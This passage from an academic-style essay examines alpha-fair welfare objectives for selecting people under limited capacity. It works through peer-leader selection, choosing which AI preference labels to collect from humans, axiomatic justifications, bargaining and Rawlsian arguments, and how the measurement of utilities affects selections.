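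When communities are connected, moving a leader from one to another can also change how many people hear the information in a third. Rahmattalabi and colleagues prove that, because of this, no objective meeting their other fairness conditions can always favour the selection with the smaller gap, even when that selection's total reach is at least as high. Suppose one choice of leaders reaches 20%, 20%, 80% and 80% of four equally large communities, and another reaches 19.5%, 50%, 50% and 80%. The first has a slightly higher total and a slightly smaller gap, but at alpha = 1 the second has a higher W because it reaches many more people in the second community. I think W ranks the two choices correctly and the gap is a crude measure, since it ignores every community between the two extremes. The problem can't arise if the communities are disconnected, and it didn't appear in the networks Rahmattalabi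 and colleagues tested.

The greedy algorithm is slow on a large network because each step requires many simulations of how the information spreads. Rui and colleagues speed it up by working backwards. They repeatedly pick a random person, trace who could have reached that person, and look for candidates who appear in many of the traces. The traces also give an estimate of the share reached in each community, but applying the alpha-fair formula to an estimate introduces an error. For example, if the true share is 0.10 and the estimates are 0.04 half the time and 0.16 the other half, the average of their square roots is 0.30, while the square root of 0.10 is 0.316. Rui and colleagues correct this error with a series expansion. They tested the method on networks of up to 72,875 people, but it is efficient only when the number of communities is small. On a network of 29,357 users of a film website,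 an alpha of 0.3 or less gave almost the same result as maximizing total reach.

Maximin is harder to handle because it isn't submodular. If two unconnected communities both start with no information, choosing a leader from either one leaves the lowest utility at zero. Adding a leader from the other then raises it, so the second choice adds more than the first. A greedy algorithm therefore has no basis for choosing its first leader. *Efficient Approximation Algorithms for Fair Influence Maximization under Maximin Constraint* (2025) finds good candidates for each group separately, where submodularity holds, and then combines them across groups. With 50 leaders on one test network, two versions of this method lost 2.4% and 3.0% of total reach and took about a second. An existing method, LP-Greedy, lost 2.9% and took over an hour. Losses were larger on other networks.

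### Choosing whose preferences to collect

Gains can also interact without spilling over to other people, and then the greedy algorithm is exactly optimal. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study such a case in *Who Should We Listen to More*. Developers train AI models on people's choices between pairs of responses. Asking people is expensive, so developers often have another AI model guess what a person would choose, but those guesses are better for some people than for others. The problem is to decide which questions should go to real people when the budget covers only some of them.

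Ding and colleagues define a person's utility as 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that stand for that person's preferences. Questions the person has answered have no error. They add 0.5 to each utility and maximize an alpha-fair objective, with an optional extra weight for a chosen group.

When one person has several questions, each answer raises that person's utility and makes the next answer worth less. Suppose alpha = 1 and ignore the added 0.5. Person P has a utility of 0.5 and two questions that would add 0.2 and 0.1. Person Q has a utility of 0.8 and one question that would add 0.15. Scored separately, P's questions get log(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 and log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18, and Q's gets log(0.95/0.8) = 0.17. With a budget of two, ranking by these scores would select both of P's questions. But after P's first answer, the second is worth only log(0.8/0.7) = 0.13, so Q's question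 should come next. The greedy algorithm selects it because it updates the scores after each choice.

Greedy selection can't fail here as it did with the peer leaders, because an answer from P never changes the value of an answer from Q. For each person, it is best to ask questions in descending order of expected error, so each question adds no more welfare than the one before it. Taking the largest available gain at each step therefore selects the largest gains across all people, and no other set of the same size can have a higher total. The proof holds for every alpha of 0 or more. It would fail if P's answers also improved the guesses about Q, but Ding and colleagues rule that out by keeping the model's guesses fixed while choosing questions.

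The errors are unknown before the questions are asked, so the algorithm maximizes an estimate of W. It estimates the errors by comparing a small model's predictions with the average prediction of three other models. The experiments used invented people, with profiles written for AI research and preferences generated by a model. Each of the four main collections had between 67 and 77 of these people, and the budget covered 20% of the questions. Average utility was about 82% with no questions asked, 85% with questions chosen at random, and 90% with the algorithm at alpha = 0. A version given all the true answers in advance reached almost 97%, so most of the algorithm's shortfall from 100% comes from the error estimates.

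Changing alpha made little difference because the utilities were close together to begin with. With equal weights, going from alpha = 0 to alpha = 6 (an exponent of −5 in the paper's notation) raised the average utility of the worst-served 10% by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. In one collection, the average utility was 0.82 overall and 0.77 for the worst-served 10%. After adding 0.5 to each, the ratio is about 1.04, which becomes about 1.25 when raised to the sixth power. So even at alpha = 6, a small gain for the worst-served people counts for only about a quarter more than the same gain for an average person.

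Alpha had a larger effect when a tenth of the people had double weight. At alpha = 0, the doubled weight sent over a third of the questions to that group. Raising alpha to 6 increased the utility of the worst-served 10% by 1.2 to 1.5 points, because the favoured group's utility had already risen and further gains to it counted for less.

Ding and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels. With alpha = 6 and the doubled weight, asking 20% of the questions closed 75% to 86% of the gap in average performance between training on guesses alone and training on all the true answers. But in the two collections where they varied the settings, the four combinations of alpha and weight gave results within 0.13 points of each other, while their method beat random choice by at least 0.37 points. So in this case, finding the questions where the guesses were wrong mattered more than deciding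 how much priority to give the worst-served.

### Selections that use different amounts of capacity

Theorem 1 also assumes that each candidate uses one place. Suppose a lender has a budget of 4, C needs a loan of 4, and A, B and D need 2 each. At alpha = 1, C has the largest individual welfare gain, 0.92, but lending to A and B instead uses the same budget and gives a total gain of 1.38. Quotas or rules about who can be selected together cause a similar problem.

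Integer programming can handle these cases. The decision maker writes each choice as a variable that can be 0 or 1, states the constraints, and has a solver search for the best combination. The formula for W is nonlinear, which Chen and Hooker describe as a computational obstacle. This obstacle doesn't arise in a selection problem if selecting one person doesn't affect another's utility. Each candidate then has only two possible utilities, so the welfare gain from selecting them can be calculated beforehand, and the solver only has to maximize the sum of the gains.

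The nonlinearity returns when one utility depends on several choices. In *Fairness in maximal covering location problems*, Blanco and Gázquez (2022) choose sites for facilities that each serve people within a limited distance, such as schools or routers. They apply the alpha-fair formula to the demand that each facility covers, combined with weights that depend on each facility's rank, to avoid filling some schools while leaving others half empty. The fairness is between facilities, and users benefit only indirectly. They rewrite the problem as a mixed-integer second-order cone program, which standard software can solve.

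## Arguments for the family and for particular values of alpha

Chen and colleagues use alpha fairness without defending it, because other people had been defending it for more than 70 years. Most of the defences they list support only one value of alpha. Nash, Harsanyi, Rubinstein and Binmore, for example, all gave arguments for alpha = 1. Justifying the whole family requires explaining why each person's term should be a power of utility (or its logarithm) and not some other curve, such as −e^(−u), which would also give more weight to the worse-off.

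### Conditions that leave only the power form

The argument starts from the assumption that only utilities matter. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, base this on the idea that two outcomes are equally good if each person is as well off in one as in the other. They cite in support Robert Goodin, who suggested that an outcome can be better than another only if it is better for at least one person. Otherwise society might make changes that help nobody and harm some people. Anyone who thinks that desert or a broken promise matters apart from its effect on utilities will reject this assumption.

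The remaining conditions are about how to rank outcomes:

- More utility is better. An outcome ranks higher if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody.
- Identities do not matter. Swapping two people's utilities makes an outcome neither better nor worse.
- Unaffected people do not matter. If some people have the same utility in both outcomes, the ranking does not depend on what that utility is.
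- Transfers to the worse-off do not count against an outcome, as long as the giver stays better off than the receiver.
- Tiny changes in utilities do not make the ranking jump.
- Multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number does not change the ranking.

If there are at least three people and all utilities are positive, the only rankings that meet these conditions are those the alpha-fair objective gives for finite alpha of 0 or more.

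The proof starts from the condition that unaffected people don't affect the ranking, so the trade-off between any two people's utilities is the same whatever everyone else has. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that this, together with continuity (the fifth condition), means a sum with one term per person can represent the ranking. The term is the same function for everyone because identities don't matter, and the function is increasing because more utility is better.

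Now let w(u) be the slope of that function, which is the weight on a small gain to somebody at utility u. If rescaling changes nothing, the ratio of the weights at 5 and 10 must equal the ratio at 50 and 100. More generally, w(ku)/w(k) = w(u)/w(1) for every u and k. Setting w(1) = 1, which only changes the units of the total, gives

w(ku) = w(k) × w(u)

So the weight at 4 is the square of the weight at 2, the weight at 8 is its cube, and so on. The only continuous functions that behave like this are powers, so w(u) = u^(−alpha). Integrating w gives the alpha-fair term, which is the logarithm at alpha = 1. If transfers to the worse-off never count against an outcome, the weight can't rise with utility, so alpha can't be negative.

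Dropping any one of the last four conditions lets in other rules that meet all the rest:

| Condition dropped | A rule that becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Unaffected people do not matter | Multiply the lowest of three utilities by 5, the middle one by 3 and the highest by 1, then add |
| Transfers do not count against an outcome | Add up the squares of the utilities |
| No jumps in the ranking | Leximin |
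| Rescaling changes nothing | Add up −e^(−gamma × u), for a fixed positive gamma |

Leximin is therefore a limit of the family, not a member, although in any one selection problem some finite alpha gives the same ranking as leximin.

Blackorby and Bossert state the theorem for utilities of any sign. This limits alpha to values below 1, because at zero utility the logarithm (used when alpha is 1) and u^(1 − alpha) (used when alpha is above 1) have no finite value. They use a separate formula for people below zero. At alpha = 0.5, a person at −4 contributes −2, or a fixed multiple of it. This formula violates the transfer condition. If two people at −4 and −1 move to −3 and −2, the sum of their terms falls from −3 to −3.15, so the rule rejects a transfer that helps the worse-off person. Priority for the worse-off therefore works as intended only if every utility is positive, which Chen and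 colleagues require anyway.

The last condition is the most doubtful. The usual argument for it is that the unit of utility is arbitrary, so changing the unit should not change a decision. But the condition also applies when everyone really becomes twice as well off, and there it is much less obvious. If hospitals are right to be more utilitarian in a crisis, when everybody is doing badly, the condition is false.

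The argument from units also fails to exclude the rival rule in the last row of the table. A decision maker who changes the unit can change gamma to match, and the ranking stays the same. With gamma = 0.139, a small gain at utility 5 counts twice as much as one at 10, and a gain at 50 also counts twice as much as one at 55. With alpha = 1, the ratios are 2 and 1.1. Choosing between these rules means deciding whether one person's priority over another should depend on the ratio of their utilities or on the difference. The ratio makes sense only if zero on the scale is meaningful, and even Nebel (2024), a philosopher, describes a scale with meaningful ratios between people as the strongest that could plausibly measure welfare.

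According to *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012), Atkinson reached the power form by building on the theory of risk that Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt had developed a few years earlier. There, the power form describes somebody who feels the same about a gamble over 10% of their wealth however rich they are, which is the rescaling condition applied to one person. Bertsimas and colleagues warn against confusing this fact about a person's attitude to risk with alpha in a welfare function, which is a judgment about how to treat different people.

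### A fairness part and an efficiency part

Engineers came to the family from another direction, by asking how to measure the fairness of a division. Lan (2019), in *Fairness*, gives the example of three users who receive 1, 2 and 3 units of a resource, compared with three who receive 1, 10 and 100. By one existing measure, the first division is about 33 times as fair as the second, and by another it is about twice as fair. Lan, Kao and colleagues (2010), in *An axiomatic theory of fairness in network resource allocation*, looked for conditions that would narrow down the choice. They used five:

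- Continuity means that the measure changes smoothly with the allocation.
- Homogeneity means that multiplying every share by the same number leaves fairness the same.
- Saturation means that the value for an equal division settles down as the number of users grows.
- Partition means that the fairness of the whole follows from the fairness within its parts and between them.
- Starvation means that giving everything to one of two users is never fairer than giving each of them half.

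Lan and Chiang (2011), in *Measuring fairness*, prove that only one family of measures meets these conditions. Within the family, one number sets how sensitive a measure is to small shares. The family includes asymmetric measures, which do not treat all users alike.

These measures depend only on shares, so 1, 2 and 3 units are exactly as fair as 100, 200 and 300. To get from there to alpha fairness, Lan and colleagues multiply the fairness measure by a power of the total. The equally distributed equivalent M, the utility level that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it, shows how this works. M is the mean utility times 1 minus the Atkinson index, so

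log M = log(mean utility) + log(1 − Atkinson index)

The first part measures efficiency and the second fairness. For a fixed number of people and a given alpha, the second part ranks divisions in the same order as the corresponding fairness measure from Lan and colleagues.

The four candidates show the split at alpha = 2. Selecting A and B gives a mean utility of 8 and an Atkinson index of 0.70. Selecting C and D gives a mean of 5.375 and an index of 0.36. Moving from the first selection to the second lowers the efficiency part by 0.40 and raises the fairness part by 0.74, so the criterion selects C and D.

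The five conditions leave open how much the fairness part should count relative to the efficiency part. Alpha fairness adds the two with equal weight. This is the most weight fairness can have if raising one person's utility without lowering anyone else's must always count as an improvement, whatever the size of the group. Suppose fairness counted double at alpha = 2. Two people with a utility of 1 each would then score 1 (before taking logs), and raising one of them to 10 would lower the score to 0.6. With equal weights, the score would rise from 1 to 1.8.

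The conditions are harder to judge than the six above. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness* (2022) describes saturation as a technical condition that ensures uniqueness. It also quotes Chen and Hooker's later remark that it is unclear how to tell whether the "rather abstract" partition condition suits a particular application.

Lan also points out that it's unclear what it means to call alpha = 3 fairer than alpha = 2. In a selection problem, it means at least that raising alpha can move a worse-off candidate up past a better-off one but never the reverse.

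### Harsanyi and alpha = 0

The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for adding up utilities without extra weights. In the first, an impartial observer ranks outcomes as if she had an equal chance of being each of the people in them. If she is rational in the standard sense, she maximizes her expected utility, which is the total utility divided by the number of people, so she would select A and B.

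The second argument, which uses no observer, assumes that each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, that society's ranking follows the same principles, and that society is indifferent between two prospects if every individual is. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that society must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities. If people also count equally, the weights are equal.

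Alpha fairness can conflict with Harsanyi's assumptions. Suppose a coin toss would leave one of two people with a utility of 9 and the other with 1, while the alternative is 5 each for certain. Each person's expected utility is 5 either way, so both are indifferent, and by Harsanyi's assumptions society should be too. But at alpha = 1, W is 2.20 however the coin lands and 3.22 without the toss, so a decision maker who judges the final outcomes would reject the toss even though neither person objects to it.

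A defender of a positive alpha can drop one of Harsanyi's assumptions. *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism* (2011) keeps the impartial observer but lets her dislike inequality in final outcomes, so she maximizes the expected value of an equally distributed equivalent. A companion paper departs from Harsanyi in another way, by giving the observer a generalized utilitarian ranking. Under certain technical assumptions, only the utilitarian rule belongs to both families.

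Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, questioned whether the utilities added up in Harsanyi's theorem measure how well off people are. These utilities represent people's choices under risk. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being because they are cautious, for example, adding up utilities is the same as applying alpha = 0.5 to well-being. The theorem therefore supports alpha = 0 for well-being only with the further claim that rational people are neutral about risks to their own well-being.

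Another argument for alpha = 0 comes from the limits of measurement. Suppose a decision maker can compare utility levels and the sizes of gains between people, but the scale has no meaningful zero. The ranking should then stay the same if everyone's utility goes up by the same amount, as well as under rescaling. Blackorby and Bossert report that, with three or more people, continuity and the conditions on identities, unaffected people and more utility leave only the utilitarian rule. If the decision maker gives up continuity and asks only for a very weak preference for equality, leximin is also possible, as are rules that use another criterion to break ties in the utilitarian total.

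That is a reason to doubt that the data can support a moderate alpha, but it doesn't show that inequality is unimportant. Kevin Roberts, who helped develop this approach in 1980, later took it as a limitation. In *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (2006), he finds that even when levels and gains can be compared between people, the available rules must ignore a range of distributional issues.

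### Bargaining and alpha = 1

Nash's argument for alpha = 1 applies to two people who can make a deal and know what each will have without one. He imposed four conditions on the solution:

- It leaves no further gain available to one person without a loss to the other.
- It treats the two alike when their situations are symmetric.
- It stays the same when options that they would not have chosen disappear.
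- It doesn't depend on the scale of either person's utility, so that multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes nothing.

To prove this, we can measure each person's utility from the no-deal point and, by the last condition, rescale each person's utility separately so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each person exactly 1. If the set of possible deals is convex, which it is if the two can use lotteries, every deal must then have a total of 2 or less, because otherwise a small move from this deal towards one with a higher total would raise the product above 1. The larger problem in which every division with a total of 2 or less is possible is symmetric, so its solution is 1 each. Removing the options that are not available in the original problem does not change this solution, and undoing the rescaling gives the original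 deal with the largest product.

Chen and Hooker object to the condition on scales. They argue that judging fairness requires saying who is worse off, which makes no sense if a decision maker may rescale one person's utilities and not another's. The objection applies to selections too. Multiplying C's baseline and benefit by 100, from 2 and 3 to 200 and 300, leaves C's welfare gain at alpha = 1 unchanged, at 0.92. The rule would still put C first, although C is now far better off than anybody else.

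Someone who doubts that utilities are comparable between people might see this as an advantage, since alpha = 1 requires only each candidate's percentage gain. But then they cannot claim that the rule favours the worse-off. It favours people with large proportional gains, and the worse-off often have these only because a given benefit is a larger percentage of a low baseline.

Nash's conditions also don't fully carry over to selections. Adding 10 to C's utilities, which raises the baseline to 12 and leaves the benefit at 3, cuts C's welfare gain to 0.22 and moves C from first place to last. This change wouldn't matter in Nash's problem, where only gains from the no-deal point count. A selection rule has to use whole utilities because somebody always gains nothing, which would make the product of gains zero. It therefore breaks one of the conditions Nash used to justify the product.

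Lan writes that the condition on removing options contributes most to making Nash's solution unique, and that replacing it with other value judgments may lead to other solutions. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution is the best-known alternative.

Other arguments for alpha = 1 come from models of how people bargain. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two people take turns proposing a deal, and each refusal causes a delay that reduces the value of any deal for both of them. Suppose the reduction is 1% per round. A proposer then offers the other person 99% of what that person would get by proposing in the next round, which is just enough for them to accept now. The two people's proposals therefore have the same product of gains. They lie on either side of the deal with the largest product, and both approach it as the loss from waiting shrinks. Ken Binmore and colleagues worked out this connection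 in 1986.

In Harsanyi's version, each side works out the largest risk of breakdown it would accept rather than give in to the other's proposal. The side that would accept the smaller risk makes the next concession, and this is always the side whose proposal has the smaller product. Concessions therefore move the two sides towards the proposal with the largest product.

These models predict what rational bargainers would agree to, but calling that agreement fair requires a further argument. Chen and Hooker point out that an unfair starting point can lead to an unfair deal. If two people divide 10 units of utility and neither would have anything without a deal, they get 5 each. If one would have 6 without a deal and the other nothing, the first gets 8 and the second gets 2. Patients on a waiting list don't bargain with each other, and if they did, the sickest would be in the weakest position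 because waiting would harm them most.

### Rawls, Hammond and the limit of large alpha

Rawls used a device like Harsanyi's impartial observer. People choose the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. As Chen and Hooker summarize the argument, no rational person would accept a policy under which she turned out to be the worst off, unless she would have been even worse off under every other policy. Repeating the argument for the second worst-off and so on leads to leximin.

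Harsanyi and Rawls disagree about how to choose behind the veil. Harsanyi's observer treats each position as equally likely, so with the four candidates she goes by the average and selects A and B. Rawls's chooser goes by the worst position and, once leximin has broken the ties, selects C and D. Rawls thought such caution reasonable when people have no basis for estimating the probabilities, care little about what they could gain above the minimum, and might otherwise end up with something intolerable. Those conditions may hold for a choice between a free society and one with slavery, but they're much less plausible for interviews, where the worst result is having to apply again.

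The label "Rawlsian" for maximin is loose for other reasons too. Rawls's difference principle compares people in different social positions by their primary goods, which are things any rational person would want, such as income and opportunities. It does not compare the utilities of individual applicants. It also ranks below both a principle of equal basic liberties and a requirement that offices and positions be open to everyone under equality of opportunity. That requirement is the part of his theory that most directly concerns who gets a job or a university place, and it does not call for choosing the applicant whose life is going worst.

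In 1976, the economist Peter Hammond supported leximin with a condition on outcomes that differ for only two people, one of whom is worse off than the other in both outcomes. Under this condition, the outcome that is better for the worse-off person is at least as good, however much the other person loses. This leads to leximin if more utility is better and identities don't matter. For example, utilities of 1.1, 1.4 and 100 are at least as good as 1, 100 and 100, because the worst-off person gains 0.1 and only one other person loses. By the same reasoning, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.4 are at least as good as 1.1, 1.4 and 100. Giving everyone 1.5 is better than that, since all three gain, so it is also better than 1, 100 and 100.

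The condition's weakness is that it is very close to the conclusion it is meant to support. Anyone who doubts that a gain of 0.5 to one person can justify a loss of 98.5 to each of two others has the same reason to doubt the first step, where a gain of 0.1 justifies a loss of 98.6.

Blackorby and Bossert give another argument for leximin, based on what the decision maker can measure. If a decision maker can tell who is worse off but can't compare the sizes of gains, then the conditions on more utility, identities and unaffected people, along with the very weak preference for equality, leave only leximin. A hospital might sometimes be in that position if it can rank patients by severity but doesn't know how much each would gain from treatment. If it has estimates of the gains, following leximin means ignoring them.

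### Priority, equality and equal weights

For any alpha above 0, the alpha-fair objective is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished this from egalitarianism, the view that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Prioritarians and egalitarians often favor the same allocation, but egalitarians have a reason to reject the condition that people who are equally well off under two allocations should not affect the choice between them.

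Suppose two people could have 4 each, or one could have 2 and the other 9, while a third person is unaffected. If the third person has 4, the first option makes everybody equal. If the third person has 10, neither option gives equality, but the second lets one person nearly catch up with the third. An egalitarian might reasonably choose the first option in the first case and the second in the other. The rule from the table that multiplies the lowest utility by 5, the middle one by 3 and the highest by 1 makes these choices. It scores the two options 36 and 31 when the third person has 4, and 42 and 47 when the third person has 10. For three people, this rule ranks outcomes by the mean utility after a deduction for the Gini coefficient, the most common measure of income inequality. For any given alpha, the alpha-fair objective ranks the two options the same way in both cases. It prefers 2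 and 9 at alpha = 1, and 4 and 4 at alpha = 2.

Prioritarians reply that valuing equality for its own sake can favour changes that help nobody. If everyone fell to the level of the worst-off, inequality would disappear, and an egalitarian has to call this an improvement in at least one way. Chen and Hooker add that a measure of equality gives no priority to the less advantaged. Under such a measure, a more equal division of money among millionaires can count as just as good as one that helps the very poor.

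For selections, a more practical reply seems to me stronger. An egalitarian has to say among whom equality matters, and the applicants for a loan this week are an arbitrary group. If the rule counted inequality among them, a new application from a rich person could reverse the order of two poor applicants. The condition on unaffected people prevents this and also lets a decision maker score each candidate separately. Egalitarians can answer that people care about being behind others, but to the extent that being behind makes someone's life worse, it already lowers that person's utility.

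Utilitarians object from the other side. They agree that $1,000 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so they already favour the poor when dividing money. But once the numbers measure utility, a gain of 1 is by definition the same benefit to anyone, and utilitarians ask why it should count for less when the person who gets it is doing well. At alpha = 1, a gain of 1 to somebody at 10 counts exactly as much as a gain of 0.5 to somebody at 5. To a utilitarian, choosing the smaller gain throws away half the benefit.

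Prioritarians answer that the two benefits are equally large, but the person at 5 has a stronger claim to help. On this view, the weight reflects how to settle a conflict between people, not how much the gain is worth to the person who gets it. In such a conflict, they argue, nobody experiences the total, and one person's gain doesn't make up for another's loss. Utilitarians can reply that they also treat people as separate, by counting each person's gains equally, and that a claim should be as strong as the benefit at stake.

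Many people share the prioritarian intuition. The median alpha in Layard and Oparina's survey was 0.48, well above 0, and that was for life satisfaction, not money. But the survey can't rule out that some respondents thought a step from 2 to 3 improves somebody's life more than a step from 9 to 10. In that case they were correcting the scale, as a utilitarian would, and a decision maker who applied an alpha of 0.48 to a more accurate measure of utility would give the worse-off more priority than those respondents intended.

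## The utilities the rule needs

Anyone applying an alpha-fair rule needs a baseline and a benefit for every candidate. These numbers must also be comparable between people, and *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) distinguishes comparisons of levels, units and zeros. If levels are comparable, it makes sense to say that C is worse off than A. If units are comparable, a gain of 1 is the same size for both. If zeros are comparable, a utility of 0 means an equally bad condition for both.

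How utilities must be measured depends on alpha. At alpha = 0, they need only common units, because where each person's zero is set doesn't affect the selection. At alpha = 1, each person's scale needs a meaningful zero, but the units can differ between people, because only percentage gains count. For every other alpha, utilities need both a common unit and a common zero.

### Changing the unit and moving the zero

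Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number k multiplies every welfare gain by k^(1 − alpha). The order of the candidates stays the same, so it makes no difference whether the scale runs to 10 or to 100.

Multiplying one person's utilities by k changes only that person's welfare gain. Exaggerating one's utilities therefore helps when alpha is below 1 and hurts when alpha is above 1. At alpha = 2, B's welfare gain in the four-candidate example is 0.109 and C's is 0.300. If B's baseline and benefit were entered at a third of their true size, B's gain would be 0.327 and B would take C's place.

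*FairFRESH* (2026), a paper on recommending food to households, has an even simpler case. Two people get one food each. The first values the two foods at 0.1 and 0.3, and the second values them at 0.2 and 0.5. The total is higher if the first person gets the first food (0.6 against 0.5). If the first person's numbers are doubled, the total is higher if that person gets the second food (0.8 against 0.7).

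Adding a constant is different, because it can change the selection even if everyone gets the same constant. At alpha = 1, the welfare gains in the four-candidate example become:

| Added to every baseline | A | B | C | D | Who gets the places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.631 | 0.902 | 1.316 | 1.792 | C and D |
| 0 | 0.588 | 0.788 | 0.916 | 0.405 | B and C |
| 3 | 0.480 | 0.560 | 0.470 | 0.118 | A and B |
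| 10 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.223 | 0.044 | A and B |

The benefits are the same in every row. The selection switches from C and D to B and C at a constant of about −0.64, and to A and B at 2.8. In this example, moving the zero therefore produces the same three selections as varying alpha with the utilities fixed. A large enough constant brings any finite alpha close to the utilitarian objective, because it makes the ratios between people's utilities close to 1.

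A value of alpha is therefore also hard to interpret until the zero of the utility scale is fixed. Suppose a hospital thinks a small gain to someone with utility 5 should count twice as much as the same gain to someone with utility 10. Alpha = 1 gives that ratio, but so does alpha = 2 if the hospital first adds 7.07 to all utilities, because (17.07/12.07)² is about 2.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, define utilities as comparable when they share a unit of measurement. They find that the unit fixes each person's utility only up to an added constant, so it doesn't determine the zero. A decision maker who trusts the unit but not the zero could use the rival rule that adds up −e^(−gamma × u), which *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) calls the Kolm–Pollak class. Adding the same constant to everyone's utility doesn't change this rule's rankings.

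### Shifting the scale to remove negative utilities

Chen and colleagues require every utility to be positive, and note that a decision maker can ensure this by a "positive translation of the utility scale if necessary". The translation makes the formula work, but it can also change which selection the rule favours.

Suppose the four candidates were measured on a scale where every utility is 3 lower. C's baseline would be −1 and D's would be −2, so adding any constant above 2 would make all the utilities positive. At alpha = 1, the rule selects C and D if the constant is 2.1, B and C if it is 3, and A and B if it is 6. Officials who follow the advice and use the same alpha could therefore make different selections, depending on the constant they add.

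One natural convention is to add the constant that raises the lowest utility in the pool to 1. Here the constant is 3, so B and C get the places. If E then applies, with a baseline of −6 and a benefit of 0.2, the constant rises to 7 and the order becomes B, A, C, E, D. A takes C's place because E applied, even though E isn't selected. The convention therefore loses a useful property of the rule, that new applicants can't change the order of those already on the list. A decision maker who shifts the scale should fix the constant before seeing the applicants.

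Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, used results from five randomized trials to compare ways of choosing who gets help. One of their measures was the product of utilities, and they scaled the utilities up to a minimum of 1 to avoid complications. The details of such an adjustment can matter a lot for an outcome like income, which can be zero. Suppose training would raise one person's income from $0 to $500 and another's from $5,000 to $10,000. Adding $1 to everyone's income first makes the gains in log income 6.22 and 0.69. Adding $1,000 makes them 0.41 and 0.61, so the second person has priority instead of the first.

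Shifting the scale assumes that the old zero was arbitrary and that the new one is meaningful. When alpha is 1 or more, a person's priority grows without limit as their utility approaches zero, so choosing the zero point means deciding who has a nearly absolute claim. It seems better to describe that condition first, such as a life so bad that almost any sacrifice by others would be justified to improve it, and then measure everyone's utility from there. People will disagree about the description, but they can understand what they are disagreeing about.

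### Why the baseline cannot be left out

Each candidate's utility should include a baseline, not only what the decision maker hands out. Leaving out baselines saves the work of estimating them, but it gives every rejected candidate a utility of 0. Somebody is always rejected, so if alpha is 1 or more, W is minus infinity for every selection and cannot rank them.

If alpha is below 1, W is finite, but the value of alpha doesn't affect who is selected. The welfare gain from selecting a person with benefit a is a^(1 − alpha)/(1 − alpha), which rises with a, so the places always go to the people with the largest benefits, as in the utilitarian selection.

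The usual fixes for zero utilities also favor the people with the largest benefits. Work on fair division, where products can also be zero, first makes as many people's utilities non-zero as possible and then maximizes the product for those people, as in *Fairness under Equal-Sized Bundles* (2025). In a selection problem, any m people who benefit give m non-zero utilities, and the product is largest for the m people with the largest benefits. Another fix adds a small constant to every gain, which *FairFRESH* treats as moving the point from which gains are measured. At alpha = 1 the score becomes log(1 + a/constant), which again rises with a.

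A third option is to count each person's utility as a share of the most that person could have. It comes from the bargaining solution of Kalai and Smorodinsky, which *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* describes as giving everyone the same fraction of their maximum. This avoids having to compare units between people. Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, use it to decide whose solar panels to turn down when the local grid is overloaded. They measure each household's gain from a fallback point as a share of the gain it could get with the grid to itself. Rescaling or shifting one household's utilities doesn't affect its share.

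This works for solar power because a household can get any fraction of its maximum. In a selection, everyone who gets a place has 100% of their possible gain and everyone else has 0%, so all selections score the same. Selections do differ if we instead measure each person's total utility, including the baseline, as a share of its maximum. A selected candidate then has a share of 1, and a rejected one has b/(a + b), which is 0.56 for A, 0.45 for B, 0.40 for C and 0.67 for D. At every alpha, the rule selects the people whose share would be lowest without a place, here B and C. They also have the largest percentage gains, so the result is always the selection for alpha = 1.

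For candidates who would all benefit, the options compare as follows:

| What counts as utility | If selected | If rejected | Who gets the places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final wellbeing | a + b | b | Depends on alpha |
| Gain from selection | a | 0 | Largest a if alpha is below 1, otherwise no answer |
| Share of one's maximum wellbeing | 1 | b/(a + b) | Largest a/b at every alpha |
| Share of one's maximum gain | 1 | 0 | All selections tie, or no answer |

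So final wellbeing is the only option here for which alpha makes a difference, but that doesn't show that wellbeing is the right thing to count. A bank might reasonably say that it is responsible for its loans and not for the rest of an applicant's life. If so, it has no use for alpha in a selection problem.

Counting gains makes more sense when both sides can gain something. *Repeated Bilateral Trade* (2026) defines a family of objectives, ranging from maximin to the Nash product, over the gains of a buyer and a seller. It assumes that equal gains have equal welfare value for both, so a gain of 5 to a rich buyer counts the same as a gain of 5 to a poor seller. Someone concerned with the worse-off would dispute that assumption.

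The choice of how to measure utility can also change which group seems to be doing badly. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, studied services for homeless households, with the estimated chance of leaving homelessness as the utility. They compared how far each group was above the result of its least helpful service with how far it was below the result of its most helpful one. Suppose the most helpful service raises the chance by 30 points over the least helpful in one group and by 10 in another. If both groups gain 10 points on average, they are equal by the first measure, but the first group is 20 points short of its best result and the second has reached its best. They prove that both measures can be equal across groups only if the groups have the same average distance between best and worst. In the records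 of a real service system, the allocation favoured households with children by one measure but not by the other.

### Selections that do harm

Sometimes the thing to allocate is a burden, such as a power cut or a landfill site. Replacing utilities with costs in the formula doesn't work. Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026) note in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* that maximizing the product of costs gives the burdens to the people who mind them most. Minimizing the product also fails, because a single person with zero cost makes the product zero however much everyone else suffers.

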